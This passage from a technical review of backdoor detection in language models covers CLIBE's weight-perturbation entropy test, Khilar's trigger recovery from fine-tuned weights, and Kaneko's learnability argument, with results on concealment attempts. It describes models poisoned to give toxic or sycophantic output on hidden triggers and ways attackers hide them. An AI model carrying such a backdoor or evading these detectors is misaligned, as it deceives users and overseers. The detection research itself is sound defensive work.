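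The method targets triggers that are not fixed words, such as a writing style. It tests every ordered pair of labels. For the pair "toxic" and "non-toxic", it takes up to 80 texts that the model confidently classifies as toxic and adjusts one attention layer until the model classifies them as non-toxic. In BERT, the limit on this adjustment typically allows a relative change of about 7% in each column of weights. The method then runs the adjusted model on other toxic texts and records the logit of "non-toxic" minus the highest other logit.

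If the adjustment has activated a backdoor, these differences should be similar for all the texts. The method therefore sorts them into narrow intervals and computes the entropy

$$-\sum_i q_i\log q_i ,$$

where $q_i$ is the share of differences in interval $i$. The entropy is low when most of the differences fall in a few intervals. If any pair of labels gives an entropy below 2.0, roughly that of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the method flags the model. In one example, the entropy was 1.11 for a backdoored model and 2.89 for an honest one.

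### The theorem behind the test

Zeng and colleagues prove that the two kinds of model respond differently in a much simpler setting. An input is a sequence of $n$ vectors in $d$ dimensions, drawn from a Gaussian distribution centred on $\mu$ for class 1 and on $-\mu$ for class −1. The model gives the sign of

$$f(X) = \sum_{i=1}^n c_i\max(w^\top X_i,\,0) - b ,$$

where the $c_i$ are fixed positive numbers that sum to 1. The trigger replaces the first vector of a class −1 input with one centred on $-\mu+\mu_t$, and the planted label is 1.

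Let $w_{\text{cl}}$ be the best weights for clean data alone and $w_{\text{bd}}$ the best weights for clean and triggered data together. Suppose that both models' outputs are within $\eta$ of the intended 1 or −1 on nearly all inputs. For a clean input of class −1, each of the following then holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$f \le -\tfrac12+\tfrac32\eta \quad\text{for any given } w' \text{ with } \|w'-w_{\text{cl}}\|\le\epsilon\|w_{\text{cl}}\|,$$

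$$f \ge 1-1.01\eta \quad\text{for some } w' \text{ with } \|w'-w_{\text{bd}}\|\le\epsilon\|w_{\text{bd}}\|.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, no small change raises the honest model's typical output above −0.35, but some small change raises the backdoored model's output to about 0.9. The proof works because the model multiplies weights by inputs, so turning $w$ slightly can have the same effect as shifting the input by $\mu_t$. The backdoored model already gives the planted label to shifted inputs, so after the turn it gives that label to ordinary inputs too.

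The theorem assumes that training has found the best possible weights for both models. It also requires $\mu$ to be long enough, $\mu_t$ to be perpendicular to $\mu$, and the length of $\mu_t$ to be $\epsilon/\sqrt2$ times that of $\mu$, with $\epsilon$ below 1/4. None of this is established for a real language model. The theorem proves that a suitable weight change exists, but not that a search using 80 texts will find it.

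This method may have more trouble detecting backdoored models whose weights are very close to an honest model's. Suppose the attacker's change to the honest model has length $r$, and the tester's change, which pushes the backdoored model towards the planted label, has length $s$. A single change of length at most $r+s$ would take the honest model to the same final weights. If $r$ is tiny, the honest model is therefore almost as easy to push towards that label as the backdoored one. The argument is not conclusive for CLIBE, which can change only one layer, while the attacker may have changed them all. Zeng and colleagues' results don't settle the matter, because they made their backdoored models by fine-tuning pretrained ones on poisoned data, not by slightly altering finished classifiers.

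### How well the test works

Zeng and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on four datasets, covering film reviews, local business reviews, toxic comments and news. The table gives the number of backdoored models detected when the trigger worked on inputs from every class.

| Trigger | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation written by a language model | 155 of 160 | 156 of 160 |
| Writing style | 157 of 160 | 147 of 160 |
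| Sentence structure | 140 of 160 | 145 of 160 |

Overall, CLIBE detected 94% of these backdoored models and wrongly flagged 3.4% of models without backdoors. PICCOLO, an earlier method that searches for trigger words, detected only about a quarter of the backdoored models. CLIBE did less well when the trigger worked on just one class of news article, detecting 96% of the backdoors triggered by style, 75% of those triggered by machine-written continuations and 58% of those triggered by sentence structure. It still detected most of the backdoored models in three attempts to conceal the backdoors.

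A false-alarm rate of 3.4% is high for screening a public site. If one model in a thousand had a backdoor, only about one in 37 flagged models would actually have one. Zeng and colleagues scanned 49 popular models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and flagged three. Two seemed harmless in further tests. The third, a toxicity classifier with over 190,000 downloads in a month, misclassified 96% of texts that had machine-written continuations. This is strong evidence of a serious weakness, but it does not show that anyone planted it.

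The researchers also adapted the method to models that write text. It detected all 20 backdoored copies of GPT-Neo and 16 of 20 backdoored copies of OPT, both with 1.3 billion parameters, and flagged no copies without backdoors. The backdoors made the models write toxic text, and the tester, who pushed each model towards toxicity, already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for. In slides for a conference talk on *CLIBE*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) say that backdoors that always produce one particular sequence of text remain difficult to detect.

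### Reading the trigger from fine-tuned weights

CLIBE can flag a model but does not identify the trigger. In a recent single-author preprint, Khilar tries to read the trigger from the difference between a fine-tuned model and a trusted reference. The method never runs the suspect model, but it needs the original model from which the suspect was fine-tuned and about five clean fine-tuned versions of that original.

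For each token $k$ in the vocabulary, the method runs the original model to find the vector $x_l(k)$ that the token typically sends into layer $l$. It then multiplies that vector by the weight difference $\Delta W$ and measures the length of the result:

$$\sigma_l(k) = \operatorname{mean}_{\Delta W}\|\Delta W\,x_l(k)\| .$$

The average is over the matrices that receive the layer's input. If the attacker's change were the rank-one matrix from the margin account, then among vectors of equal length, those pointing along the trigger's direction would make this length largest.

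The raw lengths mostly reflect the original model. In two unrelated clean fine-tuned versions, they had a correlation of 0.78 across the vocabulary. Khilar therefore compares each token's length with its average $m_l(k)$ and standard deviation $s_l(k)$ among clean models:

$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k)-m_l(k)}{s_l(k)} .$$

The method takes each token's highest score in the early layers and reports the top-scoring token with at least three letters. Without the comparison with clean models, it recovered none of three triggers that the full method recovered every time.

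Khilar fixed this rule before building the triggers for the main test. The backdoored models answered questions about capital cities, and agreed with a user's wrong suggestion when the trigger appeared. They had also learned to answer honestly after similar phrases, so a method that picked out any unusual phrase could fail. In all 14 ordinary runs, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. Eight used SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters, and six used GPT-2-medium, which is about the same size. The method also succeeded in six runs on Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, but Khilar reports these separately because that model learned the task poorly.

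Chance cannot plausibly explain these results, since each answer came from a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. But the 14 runs used only six trigger phrases, all with the same task and the same kind of misbehaviour. The test on GPT-2 was also less independent than the one on SmolLM2, because Khilar had already used the GPT-2 triggers in experiments that guided the choice of layers.

The harder tests were attempts at concealment, and the results ranged from near-complete recovery to none:

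| Attempt at concealment | Trigger token ranked first |
|---|---|
| First | 12 of 14 |
| Second | 10 of 12 |
| Third | 4 of 8 |
| Fourth | 0 of 16 |
| Fifth | 0 of 8 |

All four misses in the first two tests involved one phrase, "Pelican dossier", which the method had found when nobody tried to conceal it. According to the preprint's abstract, the fourth attempt left the backdoor intact, but according to its section on limits, the attempt had an even chance of disabling it. In the results, one version disabled the backdoor in four of eight models, and the other disabled it in none. The fifth attempt did not weaken the backdoor. In those eight models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of the network, but not in the combined ranking. A longer list of candidates would have included it, but Khilar did not measure how many false alarms this would cause.

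Finding the trigger in this way does not locate the weights that make the backdoor work. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. In another model, the trigger ranked first even though the backdoor no longer worked. The method seems to detect a trace of the attacker's training, which a different way of changing the weights might not leave.

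### Why detection and undetectability can both be possible

Zeng and colleagues and Khilar tested backdoors created by ordinary training on poisoned examples, so their successes do not contradict the undetectability theorems, which cover specially constructed models.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, explains why the way an attacker adds the backdoor matters. Let $V(x)$ be 1 if the input $x$ contains a trigger and 0 otherwise. In Kaneko's setting, information about $V$ enters training only through the labels of the attacker's examples, a set $S$. After training, anyone with the model can check whether the backdoor activates on an input. Training followed by this check is therefore a procedure that learns $V$ from labelled examples:

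$$h_S(x) = B(\mathrm{Train}(S),\,x),$$

where $B$ is 1 if the backdoor activates. If the attacker's model makes errors on at most 5% of triggered and 5% of clean inputs, $h_S$ is wrong on at most 5% of inputs overall. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same source can run the same training and expect the same accuracy. So a trigger rule that is too hard for any efficient defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install in this way.

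Kaneko tested this in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. One secret rule depended on a single position in the list. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attackers' models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models learned it with 85% to 93% accuracy. The other rule combined all 16 positions in a way that is hard to learn, and both sides' accuracy stayed within two percentage points of chance (50%). The attackers' models had partly memorised their training examples but had not learned the rule.

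The signature backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this limit because the attacker builds the rule directly into the network. Most of the small changes in the loss-landscape account come from training on labelled examples, so Kaneko's argument can apply to them if the training meets the argument's other conditions.

However, the argument assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which an unsuspecting user lacks. It is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting whether a model has one. The backdoor in random Fourier features shows the difference. Its fixed trigger is easy to copy from one example, but the backdoor is hard to detect under the theorem's assumptions.

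A defender can sometimes get examples from the model itself. Kaneko used PICCOLO to propose likely triggers and labelled them by running the backdoored model. When the trigger required one or two particular strings, these examples were as useful as correctly labelled ones. When it required three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. When it required ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

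### Three kinds of access

The table compares what testers have achieved with each kind of access. The first two rows come from the same news classifiers, so the difference between them isolates the benefit of changing the weights. The answers-only result comes from running CLIBE without its weight change. That test still used the logits, which give more information than a label alone.

| Access | Result on backdoors from ordinary training | Other requirements | Backdoors that theorems protect |
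|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 2.5% to 37.5% detected, up to 10% false alarms | Texts related to the task | Signature backdoors in any model |
| Weights only | 80% to 100% detected, up to 7.5% false alarms | Texts related to the task and honest models for tuning | Certain networks with random or obfuscated weights |
| Weights and a trusted original | Part of the trigger found in 14 of 14 runs | About five clean fine-tuned versions | Altered image classifiers disguised with random noise |

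For BERT, a test that used only the model's answers flagged backdoored models no more often than clean ones. Detection worked much better when the tester could change the weights, even without the original model for comparison.

It is less clear how much a trusted original helps. Khilar's method identifies part of the trigger, which CLIBE does not, but it also compares each suspect with clean fine-tuned versions of the same original. CLIBE uses clean models only to tune its settings. The two papers also test different models, tasks and triggers. A trusted original does not overcome every theoretical limit on detection, since the noise in Choudhary and colleagues' construction is meant to hide the backdoor even from someone who has the original weights.

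### Larger models and unfamiliar triggers

The largest models in the CLIBE tests had 1.3 billion parameters, and those in Khilar's main tests had half a billion or fewer. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose score fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. The score is the chance that the detector rates a backdoored model as more suspicious than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Kaneko tested larger models, but the defenders in the main experiments received labelled triggers, so the results don't show how well detection works at that scale without them.

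A direct test would use one family of models, from under a billion to tens of billions of parameters, and implant the same backdoors at every size. Researchers would set each detector's rule and thresholds on the smallest models, then apply them unchanged to the rest. They would also need many clean models trained in different ways. In Khilar's first version of a yes-or-no test, two of six clean models caused false alarms because their learning rate was lower than the reference models'. A correction removed both false alarms, but six models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean models with no false alarms.

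To test the detectors on unfamiliar triggers, a separate team should choose both the trigger and the misbehaviour after the detectors are final. Khilar's method should be tested on triggers made of digits, which its rule cannot report, and on writing styles, which have no single token to find. CLIBE should be tested on generated text whose harm the tester has not specified in advance. If detection still worked for new phrases but failed for new kinds of trigger, the detectors would be recognising particular attacks rather than backdoors in general.

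The same experiment could vary how far the attacker moves the weights of a finished honest model while keeping attack success fixed. If the detection rate fell towards the false-alarm rate as the changes got smaller, the smallest changes would be the hardest to find, even without cryptography. If the detection rate stayed high, even a very small change from ordinary training would leave a usable trace.
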